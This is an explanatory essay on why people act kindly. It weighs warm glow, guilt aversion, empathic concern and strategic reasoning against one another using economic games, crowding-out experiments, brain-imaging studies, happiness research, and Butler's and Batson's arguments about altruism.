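# Why people are kind: felt emotion or strategic reasoning

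## The question and the terms it needs

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits someone else, whatever the motive. It ranges from holding a door to donating a kidney, and much of it benefits strangers whom the helper will never meet again. Biologists, psychologists and economists have long disagreed about what motivates people to act kindly. People may act on a feeling, such as pleasure in giving or guilt at refusing, or they may have worked out that being kind will benefit them.

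Suppose a woman finds a wallet with forty dollars in it on a station bench and spends her lunch hour returning it to its owner. She may have enjoyed doing so. Economists use the term warm glow for the private satisfaction a giver gets from the act of giving, apart from the good it does. She may have felt that the owner was counting on whoever found the wallet, and returned it to avoid feeling bad about letting him down, which is guilt aversion. She may have pictured him going through his pockets and felt sorry for him. Psychologists call this empathic concern and distinguish it from being distressed oneself. She may have acted from habit. Or she may have reasoned that the owner might offer a reward, that a colleague had seen her pick the wallet up, and that a reputation for honesty is worth more to her than forty dollars. This is explicit strategic reasoning, which means choosing an act by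 working out how others will respond and how their responses will affect oneself.

The finder could have other motives for returning the wallet. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* presents a scheme by the psychologist Michael Tomasello that sorts motives by whose interests come first: the other person's (sympathy), both people's equally (fairness), or those of a shared undertaking (commitment, resentment and guilt). On this scheme, she could return it without pleasure or pity, because she thinks the owner has as good a claim to his money as she has to hers. She could also return it because she fears the police. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* points out that a purely selfish person may refrain from theft only to escape punishment and will look altruistic in doing so. A single act can also have more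 than one motive.

Researchers have tried to define prosocial behaviour without specifying why the actor wants someone else to benefit. Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, require the act to be voluntary and intentional, and to actually benefit someone else. If the finder posts the wallet and the parcel is lost, her act doesn't count. Li, Déniz and colleagues (2025), in *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes*, reply that the intention to benefit someone should be enough, and give the example of a toddler who offers toys to an upset adult but fails to console her. Kopp and colleagues avoid the word "altruism" because different fields define it differently. Many psychologists reserve it for acts motivated by concern for another's welfare, behavioural economists for acts that cost the actor something, and biologists for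 acts that reduce the actor's own survival and reproduction, whatever the motive.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

Someone who asks why the woman returned the wallet may want either of two different answers. The evolutionary biologist Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, illustrated the difference with a warbler that left New Hampshire for the south on the night of 25 August. He gave four causes for its departure and considered all of them legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain signals from the environment, while the screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution and stays. The days had shortened past a certain point, so the warbler was physiologically ready to leave. Finally, a cold air mass came over that day.

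Mayr called the day length and the cold, which acted on the warbler's physiology, the proximate causes of its migration. He called the winter food shortage and the bird's genetic disposition the ultimate causes. He held that a complete understanding needs both, and that biologists had wasted effort on many heated arguments in which one side was talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones. Nothing in his account requires the warbler to know that insects disappear in winter, and this matters for kindness. Mayr added that individuals can act purposefully, but natural selection has no purposes.

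Two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen split the subject into four questions, which *Symmetry-based reciprocity* lists as ontogeny (how the behaviour develops in an individual's lifetime), phylogeny (how it arose among the ancestors of the species), proximate causation (what sets it off now) and ultimate function (what it contributes to survival and reproduction). Biologists usually count development and present mechanism as proximate, and the other two as ultimate. Development needs separate treatment here because the same guilt may come from a person's temperament, parents or religion. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, say that ultimate explanations deal with why a behaviour exists and proximate ones with how it works.

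In the wallet example, the proximate mechanism is whatever feeling, habit or calculation led the woman to act. The ultimate explanation is the reason evolution favoured that mechanism. Robert Trivers proposed the best-known ultimate explanation, reciprocal altruism, in which a tendency to give costly help to non-relatives can spread if the recipients are likely to repay it. Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, says it is completely mistaken to infer from this that people help because they expect repayment. He notes that Trivers himself allowed that the pattern might come from shrewd calculation, but also from generosity, gratitude and moral aggression.

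Specialists have also mistaken evolutionary explanations for claims about motive. Ernst Fehr, Samuel Bowles, Herbert Gintis and others argue that many people are "strong reciprocators", who reward cooperation and punish cheating even when they cannot expect to gain. Vromen observes that, to sharpen the contrast, they often describe the reciprocal altruist as someone who helps only in expectation of a return, although Bowles and Gintis write elsewhere that ultimate, or evolutionary, explanations do not address motives. The opposite mistake also occurs. When one team asked why people pay to punish those who break norms, and suggested that punishing gives satisfaction, critics took this for a failed evolutionary explanation. Vromen thinks the team was asking about motive and gave the right kind of answer.

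The claim that reciprocity benefits those who practise it is compatible with every account of why the woman returned the wallet. Suppose that honest people in her town do better over a lifetime because others trust them with work and credit. Her neighbours see that she returned the wallet, but not why. She gets the same benefit whether she enjoys returning things, dreads the guilt, pities the owner, acts from habit or keeps track of favours. Proof that honesty is beneficial would therefore not establish her motive. In *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues (2020) start by noting that evolutionary models show that cooperation can arise through reciprocity, but that it remains unclear which motives drive people to reciprocate, and recent evidence suggests that these motives differ from person to person.

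*Symmetry-based reciprocity* lists three ways animals reciprocate, which make very different demands on the mind. In symmetry-based reciprocity, two animals help each other because both respond to something they share, such as closeness or kinship. In attitudinal reciprocity, an animal answers a partner's friendliness with friendliness. Only calculated reciprocity involves keeping track of favours given and received.

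Kevin Laland and colleagues object to drawing such a firm line between proximate and ultimate causes. They argue that causes run in both directions because people learn norms, the norms determine who gets food and mates, and this changes which inherited dispositions succeed. A psychological mechanism would then be part of the evolutionary explanation. Vromen accepts this account but replies that the influences follow one another in time, so one can still ask separately what moves a person today and how she came to be that way. His reply seems right, and this separation is enough to address the question about the wallet.

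### Feeling, speed and self-interest

Discussions of kindness often treat three separate contrasts as one: emotional against unemotional, fast against slow, and other-regarding (aimed at someone else's good) against self-regarding (aimed at one's own). They compare a warm, quick, generous response with a cold, slow, selfish one.

How quickly people act doesn't show whom they are trying to benefit. A father who spends three evenings comparing life insurance policies, down to the monthly premium, is slow and calculating, but he does it out of love for his children. This is not explicit strategic reasoning in the sense above, because the benefit he is working out is theirs. A driver who darts into the last parking space ahead of someone who was waiting for it decides in a second, and he does it for himself.

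Emotion does not show whether a kind act is aimed at someone else's welfare. A finder who returns a wallet purely to stop feeling guilty acts from emotion, but her aim is her own relief. A man who set up a monthly payment to a famine charity years ago because he wanted fewer people to go hungry is aiming at other people's welfare, even if he now renews it each January with little feeling. Emotion and speed also do not always go together. Someone can feel guilty for a week before she posts the wallet, while a shopkeeper who has practised his smile can produce it instantly and feel nothing.

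These distinctions matter when interpreting evidence. An experiment showing that people give faster than they refuse is evidence about how quickly they decide. Concluding that they give out of feeling, or that their giving is unselfish, requires a further argument.

### Four games and what giving in them can show

Experimenters study motive by putting people in simple situations with real money at stake. Most of the evidence comes from four games. Researchers can run each as a one-shot game, with no later consequences, or as a repeated game, in which the same players meet again.

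In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With typical figures:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | Ann $3, Ben $3 | Ann $0, Ben $5 |
| Ann defects | Ann $5, Ben $0 | Ann $1, Ben $1 |

The order of the payoffs makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, write it as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator ($5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation ($3), P is the punishment for mutual defection ($1), and S is the "sucker's payoff" ($0). Ann earns more by defecting whatever Ben does, $2 more if he cooperates and $1 more if he defects. Yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

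If Ann plays once, anonymously, and understands the payoff table, she has no sound reason to expect that cooperating will earn her more from the game. She may still cooperate because she cares about Ben, enjoys being generous, feels that he expects it of her, or is used to cooperating elsewhere. If she defects, her motive is also unclear, because she may want the $5 or may only fear ending up with nothing.

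Cooperation is weaker evidence of kindness when a game is repeated. Suppose Ben plays tit for tat, a rule that cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the previous round. Over ten rounds, Ann earns $30 by always cooperating and $14 by always defecting ($5 once, then $1 nine times). She earns the most, $32, by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round. A wholly selfish Ann would therefore look kind in nine of the ten rounds. Ben's rule takes no foresight to follow. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), Anatol Rapoport entered it in Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, where it beat strategies written to be selfish, and it won again against a larger field who knew of its success. In game theory, a "strategy" is any rule for choosing moves, and a player can follow one without reasoning about anything.

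The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four people get $10 each and can put any amount into a common fund, which is doubled and split equally. Each dollar contributed therefore returns 50 cents to every player, including the contributor. If all four contribute everything, each ends with $20. If one holds back while the other three contribute everything, he ends with $25 and they end with $15 each. Contributions are ambiguous in the same way as cooperation between two players, and many people will also give only if they think the others are giving. Fehr and Simon Gächter added an option to pay to punish those who held back. Vromen reports that about 84% of subjects used it at least once, and that average contributions rose over the rounds, when they normally fall. But when punishment is possible, people may contribute because they fear it.

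In the dictator game, one person receives $10 and decides how much, if any, to give to another, who has no say. A gift of $3 leaves the giver with $7 and brings nothing back, so of the four games this one best rules out a return from the recipient. People often give anyway, just as they often cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, according to Raihani and Bshary. But someone who gives $3 might do so from concern, warm glow or guilt, or to look decent in front of the experimenter. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse. If Ann proposes to keep $8 and Ben turns down his $2, both get nothing. A recipient who wanted only money would accept any positive sum, but people who expect refusals have a selfish reason to offer more, so an even split may reflect either fairness or fear of refusal.

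Comparing games gives better evidence of why people give than any single game does. If people offer $5 when the recipient can refuse and $2 when the recipient cannot, we can reasonably attribute most of the $3 difference to the threat of refusal, but the remaining $2 needs another explanation. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic games*, recommend choosing and combining games in this way to study the underlying psychological processes. These comparisons still require players to understand the rules. Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) addressed the concern that some giving is just confusion, which arose because participants in earlier research gave money to a computer.

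Three questions remain. The first is which of these mechanisms operates in ordinary people, and in what mixture. The second is how the mechanism affects predictions of what people will do. The woman who enjoys returning wallets and the woman who calculates will behave alike while a colleague is watching, but they may well behave differently on an empty platform. The third is whether a learner, such as an animal, a child or a trained program, has to understand strategy to be kind.

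## Pleasure in giving and guilt at refusing

Economists introduced the idea of warm glow to explain a puzzle about taxes and charity. They had assumed that a donor wants a charity to do its work and doesn't care whose money pays for it. If the government taxes such a donor $10 and gives it to the charity, she will cut her own gift by $10, because the charity will still have the amount she wanted it to have. The public money completely crowds out her private gift.

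Real donors don't seem to react so strongly. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, cites estimates from records of actual giving that a dollar of public money displaced 28, 13 or about 5 cents of private money. He adds that if donors cared only about the total, the share of people who contribute would shrink towards zero as the economy grew, which poorly describes how the American Red Cross raises its money.

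James Andreoni had already proposed a remedy in two papers. The second, Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, names social pressure, guilt, sympathy and a desire for warm glow as possible reasons for giving besides altruism. In his model a donor's satisfaction depends on the money she keeps for herself (x), everything the charity receives (G) and her own gift (g). Her gift counts twice, as EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* points out, once as part of the total and once as something she enjoys privately. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, use a version simple enough to calculate with:

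U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

U is the donor's satisfaction, and she chooses the gift that makes it as large as possible. The logarithm (ln) rises ever more slowly, so each extra dollar matters less to her than the last. The weight α measures how much she cares about the charity's total, and β how much she cares about having given. Economists call her a pure altruist if β is zero and an impure altruist if both weights are positive. An "altruist" in this sense need not care about other people, since someone who pays towards cleaning the lake she swims in also wants a larger total, whoever provides it.

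Three donors each have $100, and a charity already receives $20 from other people. The first donor is a pure altruist with α = 0.5, so she wants the charity to receive half of the total of her income and other people's gifts. Half of $120 is $60, and others have given $20, so she gives $40. The second cares only about warm glow, with β = 0.4, and gives 40% of her income whatever anyone else does, which is also $40. The third has both motives (α = 0.25, β = 0.2), and her best gift is $40 too, so an observer could not tell the three apart by their gifts.

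Now the government gives the charity $10 more. The result depends on whether it taxes the donor to pay for this or finds the money elsewhere.

| Donor | Gift before | Gift after, if she is taxed $10 | Charity's total after the tax | Gift after, if the $10 comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | $40 | $30 | $60 | $35 |
| Both motives | $40 | $33.92 | $63.92 | $38.20 |
| Warm glow only | $40 | $36 | $66 | $40 |

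The pure altruist undoes the tax completely. Her income has fallen to $90 and others' gifts have risen to $30, so the sum is still $120 and she still wants the charity to have $60. The warm-glow donor gives $4 less only because she is poorer. When the money comes from elsewhere, she doesn't change her gift, because the tax-funded grant doesn't affect her pleasure in giving.

### Crowding out in the laboratory

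Experimenters have looked for this difference by imposing small taxes on people who are about to give. Gary Bolton and Elena Katok used two dictator games, one in which the giver started with $18 and the recipient with $2, and another in which they started with $15 and $5. A giver who cared only about the final division would give $3 less in the second game. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues report that gifts fell by about 74% of that amount.

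Andreoni ran a public goods game with 108 economics students in groups of three. Each had seven tokens, and he set the payoffs so that players who cared only about money would settle on contributing three each to a shared fund. In some groups he took two tokens from every player as a tax and put them into the fund, so that such players would add only one more. Taxed players added more than one, and their contributions, including the tax, were 0.57 tokens per player higher than in the untaxed groups. The tax had therefore reduced voluntary giving by 71.5% of its value. This crowding out rose to 84% in the last round before he reshuffled the groups, when nobody could hope to encourage the same partners again, so part of the extra giving may have been strategic. Andreoni also warned that the averages could understate crowding out because taxed players could not take their two tokens back.

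Other laboratory experiments have found anything from zero to complete crowding out. Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston found both extremes, depending on how they described the tax to participants. The wording could hardly have changed participants' motives that much, but it might have changed their sense of having given something.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues object that a single measurement cannot separate the motives anyway. Suppose a donor with $40 cuts her gift by 80 cents for each dollar of tax when other people are giving $10. She may care four times as much about the charity's total as about having given (α = 0.40, β = 0.10). But a donor who cares only about warm glow, and likes it enough to give away 80% of her income, will also cut her gift by 80 cents when she loses a dollar. The two donors should behave differently as the charity gets richer. Extra money then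 does less good, so the mixed donor's altruistic motive weakens while her pleasure in giving remains, and her gifts should respond less and less to what others give.

To test this, the experimenters needed a charity whose whole income they controlled. They paired each of 85 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child, aged one to twelve, whose home a fire had badly damaged. Each student could keep her money or give some of it towards books, which the Red Cross would hand to the child straight after the fire. A foundation contributed a fixed sum, and the students knew that nobody else was buying the child books. Each student decided how much to give under six different budgets, and the experimenters carried out one of the six decisions, chosen at random. The decision forms bore only a claim-check number, so students could not gain a reputation for generosity.

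When the foundation's share rose from $4 to $10 and the student's own money fell from $46 to $40, students cut their gifts by 97 cents for each dollar the foundation added. This is close to complete crowding out, so an experiment that tested only this change would have suggested that they were pure altruists. When the foundation's share rose from $28 to $34, with the same $6 loss to the student, they cut their gifts by 82 cents per dollar. A mixture of motives predicts this smaller cut, but the statistical evidence for the difference is fairly weak (p = 0.07). The result was clearer in a second comparison, which fixed the student's own money at $40. An extra dollar from the foundation reduced gifts by 64 cents when the child had few books coming and by 42 cents when the child had many (p = 0.013).

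The best-fitting weights for the group were 0.594 on the child's total and 0.021 on having given. When the weights were fitted to each student separately, 37 students looked like pure altruists, 33 had both motives and eight cared only about warm glow. In an earlier version of the paper, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues called warm glow weak and said altruism largely explained the giving.

This conclusion holds for a donor who is a child's only hope of getting more books. Using the same weights, the researchers calculate that once other people had given about $62, a student with $40 would add another dollar almost entirely for the warm glow. Most charities take in far more than that, so people who value warm glow only slightly may still give to a large famine appeal mainly for that feeling, even though they would give to a single child mainly to help the child.

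The weight β covers any private benefit that depends on the donor's own gift, so it also does not identify a feeling. To illustrate a donor moved only by warm glow, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues describe someone who feels guilty unless she has given away a certain percentage of her income. She gives to escape discomfort, but the equation treats her the same as someone who gives for pleasure. Evren and Minardi (2011) define warm glow proper as a liking for the freedom to be selfish, which suggests a way to recognise it. A person who enjoys being generous wants to have the selfish option even though she plans to refuse it, because she cannot be generous without a choice. Someone who gives to avoid guilt has no such reason to welcome the choice, and may wish that nobody had asked her.

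### Reward regions in forced and free giving

Choices show which trade-offs donors make, but donors could make the same choices without feeling anything. So two teams scanned people's brains while money went to charity, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of which regions are more active. They focused on the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds when people receive money or food.

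Jorge Moll and colleagues (2006) scanned 19 people who were deciding whether to donate to or oppose real charities, sometimes at a cost to themselves. According to *The neurobiology of collective action*, parts of the striatum were more active when people donated to charities they favoured than when they donated to ones they did not. Donating activated some of the same brain regions as receiving money, but it had a stronger effect on the subgenual cortex, which has a role in the rewards of attachment to other people.

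People in Moll's study always had a choice, so their striatum might have responded to the charity's gain or to their own part in it. Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart separated the two in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations* (2007). They gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them while a computer proposed transfers from their accounts to a food bank. Half of the transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could accept or refuse the rest. A pure altruist should welcome the food bank's gain even when she has no say in it, while someone who wants warm glow should respond only to gifts she chooses to make.

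Harbaugh and colleagues found activity in reward areas even during the compulsory transfers, which fits pure altruism. The activity was greater when the women gave voluntarily, which fits warm glow. Mukherjee (2013) also reports this increase in *Concerns with attempts by neuroeconomics to answer the philosophical question*. Some of the increase could arise because people who can choose will turn down the transfers they dislike and so end up with better payoffs, but Harbaugh and colleagues concluded that this did not account for all of it.

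They also used the scans to predict behaviour. They called a woman an altruist if her brain responded more to money reaching the food bank than to money reaching her, and an egoist if the reverse. The altruists gave nearly twice as often as the egoists, according to NIH (2007), but with 19 people a few unusual donors can produce or hide a difference that large.

Studies of larger groups of young people suggest the same. Sipes, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-General Developmental “Do-GooD” Network Model of Prosocial Cognition in Adolescence*, review an experiment in which 160 people aged 11 to 21 saw a charity gain money. Those with a stronger response in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, tended to donate more afterwards. Another experiment in the review found only a weak link between such activity and what people feel. Among 142 participants aged 8 to 19, the response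 in the nucleus accumbens to a parent's winnings correlated with reported pleasure at 0.25 for mothers and 0.28 for fathers, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in pleasure.

The scans therefore support the view that people value a charity's gain, and value it more when they bring it about. They are weaker evidence that a felt glow moved anyone to give. The striatum responds to many things people want, including money, and a brain region can respond to the prospect of a good outcome before the person notices any pleasure, or when they notice none. In *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, Orui, Inoue and colleagues (2025) count both experiments as studies of costly giving for another's benefit, rather than of giving that may be strategic. They also list a 2010 study by Todd Hare and colleagues that again compared voluntary with compulsory donations.

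### Happiness after spending on others

A simpler way to find out whether giving feels good is to ask people afterwards. In *Spending Money on Others Promotes Happiness* (2008), Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 people either $5 or $20 each to spend by five o'clock that afternoon. Some had to spend the money on themselves, and the others on a gift for someone else or a donation to charity. That evening, those who had spent the money on others were happier on average. The amount they received made no detectable difference.

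The earlier experiment was small, with 46 people divided among four conditions. *Does Spending Money on Others Promote Happiness?* (2020), by Aknin, Dunn and colleagues, tested the question again with much larger samples and hypotheses registered before data collection. In the first experiment, 712 students bought something either for themselves or for a stranger in need, and those who bought for the stranger were happier just afterwards. In the second, 1,950 adults recalled a time they had spent money on themselves or on someone else, and the two groups did not differ as predicted. The researchers suspected that people had not taken the task seriously, so they made it more engaging and ran it again with 5,199 adults. This time, those who recalled spending on others were happier, but only slightly. Buying something for a person in need seems to raise happiness more than remembering an old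 purchase.

In reviews, the average effect is small. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues combined 27 experiments with 4,045 participants in *Happy to Help?* (2018) and found that acts of kindness raised the helper's well-being by 0.28 standard deviations. If we picked at random one person who had performed a kind act and one who had not, the kind one would be happier about 58% of the time. Bryant Hui and colleagues covered 201 samples and nearly 200,000 people in *Rewards of Kindness?* (2020) and found a correlation of 0.13 between prosocial behaviour and well-being. Much of that evidence is not experimental, so the correlation may arise because happy people are more willing to help.

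Even if giving makes people a little happier, they may not give in order to be happy. A woman who runs for her train every morning gets fitter, but she runs to catch the train. In the spending experiments, people did not choose to be generous, because the experimenters told them whom to spend the money on. This random assignment makes the experiments good evidence about the effects of giving, but it also means they show little about why people give when nobody tells them to.

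People's forecasts also count against the idea that they give in order to be happy. When Dunn and colleagues described their experiment to other students and asked which condition would make them happiest, most chose spending the money on themselves. Someone who gives in order to be happy must expect giving to make her happy. These students expected the opposite, so if they give to charity on an ordinary day, they probably have another reason. Their answers concerned a windfall of a few dollars, though, and the same students might look forward to giving a friend a birthday present.

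Pleasure could still help produce kindness without being its aim. A man who felt good after his last donation may give more readily at the next appeal, without thinking about his feelings. In that case the pleasure is part of the proximate mechanism, because it has strengthened his habit of giving, but he is not giving for the sake of the pleasure.

### Guilt as the cost of letting someone down

Economists have also modelled the bad feeling that comes from refusing. The standard version, from Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg's *Guilt in Games* (2007), starts with the money a person receives and subtracts a penalty for disappointing someone:

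utility = own payoff − θ × (what I believe you expect to get − what you actually get)

The penalty applies only if the other person gets less than I believe she expects. The weight θ (theta) measures how sensitive I am to guilt. Someone with θ = 0 cares only about the money.

The usual setting is a trust game, in which one player decides whether to let another determine her payoff. Suppose Ann can end the game at once, leaving her and Ben with $5 each, or trust him with $20. If she trusts him, he can split the money equally or keep it all. They play once and never meet again. Let Ben's θ be 1.5.

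If Ben thinks that Ann gave him an even chance of sharing, he believes she expects $5 on average. Keeping everything would leave her $5 short, and his guilt about that reduces the value of his $20 by 1.5 × 5 = 7.5, to 12.5. Sharing gives him $10 and no guilt, so he keeps the money. If instead he thinks she was 80% sure he would share, he believes she expects $8. Guilt then lowers the value of keeping everything by 12, to 8, so he shares. With the same money at stake, he switches to sharing once he believes she expects more than about $6.67.

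If guilt aversion is the finder's only motive, she has more reason to return the lost wallet to an owner who is confident of getting it back than to one who has given up hope. People who expect little from others would therefore tend to receive less help.

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested the theory in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). In their trust game, player A could take $5 for each of them or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could take $14 and leave A nothing, or take $10 and have a die rolled that gave A $12 five times out of six and otherwise nothing. Because of the die, an A who got nothing could not be sure that B had taken the $14, so fear of exposure gave B little reason to choose the die. In some sessions B could first send A a written message, and many wrote promises.

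Without messages, 44% of the 45 B players chose the die. With messages, 67% of 42 did, and the share of A players who trusted B rose from 56% to 74%. The experimenters also asked the B players what they thought A expected of them. Those who believed A was counting on them more were more likely to choose the die. According to the guilt-aversion account, a promise works by raising expectations that the person who made it would then feel guilty about disappointing.

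The link between beliefs and choices has another possible explanation, which is that people tend to assume others think as they do. A man who means to share may suppose that most people would share, and therefore that Ann expects it of him. His belief about her expectation would then come from his own generosity instead of causing it. To test this, Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, asked recipients what they expected to get and passed the answers on to the people deciding, who no longer had to guess. If guilt aversion affected their choices, those facing higher expectations should have given more. The correlation between expectations and generosity was close to zero in a dictator game and in two kinds of trust game.

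This result counts seriously against the simple model, because the experiment changed the one thing that is supposed to matter. Expectations may still weigh on people, but only when they have helped to create them. The deciders had promised nothing, and may have felt no responsibility for a stranger's hope of getting half the money. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) tested promises directly. After players had exchanged messages, Vanberg gave some of them a new partner, who had received a promise from somebody else. These players knew that their new partner had grounds to expect good treatment, yet they did not honour that promise as they did their own. Breaking their word seems to trouble people in itself, beyond the disappointment it causes.

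Psychologists use "guilt" more broadly than the equation does, which may be part of the difficulty. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* (Pulcu, Zahn and Elliott, 2013) reviews work that separates guilt at breaking one's own moral rules from guilt at another person's misfortune. It also describes a scanning study in which the two activated different parts of the frontal brain. Someone with the first kind keeps a promise whether or not anyone is relying on it. The second kind can arise without any broken expectation. For example, transplant patients have felt guilty towards people still on the waiting list, whom they had not let down. Such guilt may motivate giving in the dictator game, where one player is better off by pure luck.

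Pulcu and colleagues also distinguish guilt from shame. Guilt tends to make people repair the harm they have done, while shame makes them withdraw from others and so reduces their generosity. Many researchers treat guilt as the more private of the two and shame as the more public. In practice the feelings are hard to separate. In one brain-scanning study, people recalled events that had made them feel guilty and rated those events about as high for shame as for guilt. An experimenter who sees somebody give after recalling a guilty memory therefore can't be sure which feeling prompted the gift.

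Guilt aversion, as economists define it, is mentally demanding because Ben has to form a belief about Ann's belief. This takes theory of mind, the ability to represent what another individual wants, believes or feels. He does not have to predict what she will do next or what he will gain from his choice, because he moves last and she can neither reward nor punish him. At most, he has to foresee how he would feel if he kept the money.

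## Concern for the other person, and whether pleasure is the aim

Warm glow and guilt are the giver's own feelings, and psychological hedonists think such feelings explain everything people do. They hold that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and relief from pain, and want everything else, including other people's welfare, as a means to these. Hedonism is one version of psychological egoism, which also allows for other self-interested aims, such as wealth or fame.

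The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* illustrates egoism with a story about Abraham Lincoln. He was arguing that everyone is self-interested deep down when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. His companion thought this disproved the theory. Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the old sow worrying about them.

Lincoln claimed that he wanted the piglets to live only as a means to his own peace of mind. Philosophers call a desire of this kind instrumental, and they call a desire ultimate if the person wants the thing for its own sake. (This sense of "ultimate" is unrelated to the ultimate explanations of evolutionary biology.) Hedonists and their opponents therefore disagree about whether anyone ever wants another person's good for its own sake. The fact that people always act on their own desires does not support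 hedonism. A woman who wants a stranger to get his wallet back satisfies her desire when he gets it, but only in the sense that what she wanted has happened. She may not have been seeking a pleasant feeling.

### Butler's stone

The clergyman Joseph Butler published the best-known objection to hedonism in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that people without an appetite for food would enjoy eating it no more than swallowing a stone. Similarly, the finder of a lost wallet can enjoy the owner's relief only if she already wanted him to have his money back. Her pleasure depends on a desire for something other than pleasure, so pleasure cannot be all she wants.

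The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson replied in *Unto Others* (1998) that this conclusion does not follow. Butler's argument supports the following sequence of causes:

desire that the owner gets his money → returning the wallet → pleasure

A hedonist can accept all of it and add an earlier step:

desire for pleasure → desire that the owner gets his money → returning the wallet → pleasure

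Butler has shown that the finder wants the owner to have his money, but not that she wants this for its own sake. Butler could insist that she would feel no pleasure unless she did, but then he would be assuming what he set out to prove.

The hedonist still has to explain why the owner's relief would please the finder if she cares about it only for the pleasure it gives her. He might answer that some pleasures need no earlier desire. A person can happen to smell a rose, enjoy it, and later go looking for roses. The finder may have discovered in the same way that other people's relief feels good.

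Butler's argument does defeat a common case for hedonism, which is that people enjoy helping and so must help for the pleasure. They may enjoy it only because they already wanted the other person's good.

Sober and Wilson rejected hedonism on other grounds. They argued that a hedonistic parent looks after her baby only while she believes that doing so will bring her more pleasure, or spare her more pain, than anything else she could do. A parent who wants the baby to be well for its own sake doesn't need that belief, so she is a more reliable carer, and natural selection should have favoured her. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that evolution could have made the belief too firm for ordinary evidence to shake, in which case a hedonistic parent could be just as reliable.

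Research on rats has also weakened an argument for hedonism. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued in 1990 that the part of the brain that drives action also produces pleasure, which would make pleasure the basic reward. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues later manipulated rats' brains and found that an animal's motivation to get something can be separated from its enjoyment of it.

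### Batson's escape experiments

From around 1980, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tried to settle the question by experiment. They studied empathic concern, a family of feelings that includes sympathy, compassion and tenderness. In-Mind's *Altruism* describes it as feeling for another person rather than feeling as that person feels. Batson's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* gives the example of an unconscious accident victim, who feels nothing but for whom other people can feel concern.

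Empathic concern and personal distress usually lead to different behaviour. Weiß, Iotzov and colleagues (2022) explain in *The bright and dark sides of egoism* that a distressed person helps only if she can't withdraw, whereas a compassionate person keeps helping until the other person is safe. But both motives can lead people to donate. In one study the paper cites, people who donated just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 most often gave their own distress as the reason. A year later, donors most often said they wanted to relieve the suffering of others.

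Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis holds that empathic concern makes people want to help the other person for that person's own sake. Showing that people who feel concern help more is not enough to establish this, because a hedonist would expect the same result, since concern may be unpleasant and helping may end it. Batson therefore looked for situations in which a selfish person could get what she wanted more easily by not helping.

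In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson, Bruce Duncan and colleagues had 44 women students watch, one at a time, what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she did a task. The broadcast was actually a recording, and Elaine was working for the experimenters.

Some weeks earlier each student had answered questions about her values and interests. She now read a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly completed, with answers either very similar to her own or very different. People tend to feel more concern for someone similar to them, so the experimenters used the answers to create a high-concern group and a low-concern group. After two rounds Elaine was clearly suffering, and she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The assistant suggested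 that the student watching might take her place. If they refused, half of the students could go home at once, while the others would have to watch eight more rounds.

A student who wants only to end her own distress should go home when she can, however much concern she feels. A student who wants Elaine's suffering to end achieves nothing by going home. These are the proportions who agreed to take the shocks:

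| | Elaine dissimilar (low concern) | Elaine similar (high concern) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18% (2 of 11) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| Hard to leave | 64% (7 of 11) | 82% (9 of 11) |

Students with little concern for Elaine behaved as a hedonist would expect, and mostly helped only if they would otherwise have to keep watching. Those with more concern usually helped in either case. Among students who could stop watching, two of the eleven with little concern helped, compared with ten of the eleven with more. The groups were tiny, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

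Batson's team ran six experiments of this kind, with different people in need and different ways of making it easy to leave. Five gave the same pattern. In the sixth, they told participants that the shocks would be clearly painful, and even people who felt considerable concern tended to help only when it was hard to leave. Someone can care about Elaine for her own sake and still care more about avoiding severe pain, so this result does not refute the hypothesis. But it shows that concern for a stranger can be fairly easy to outweigh.

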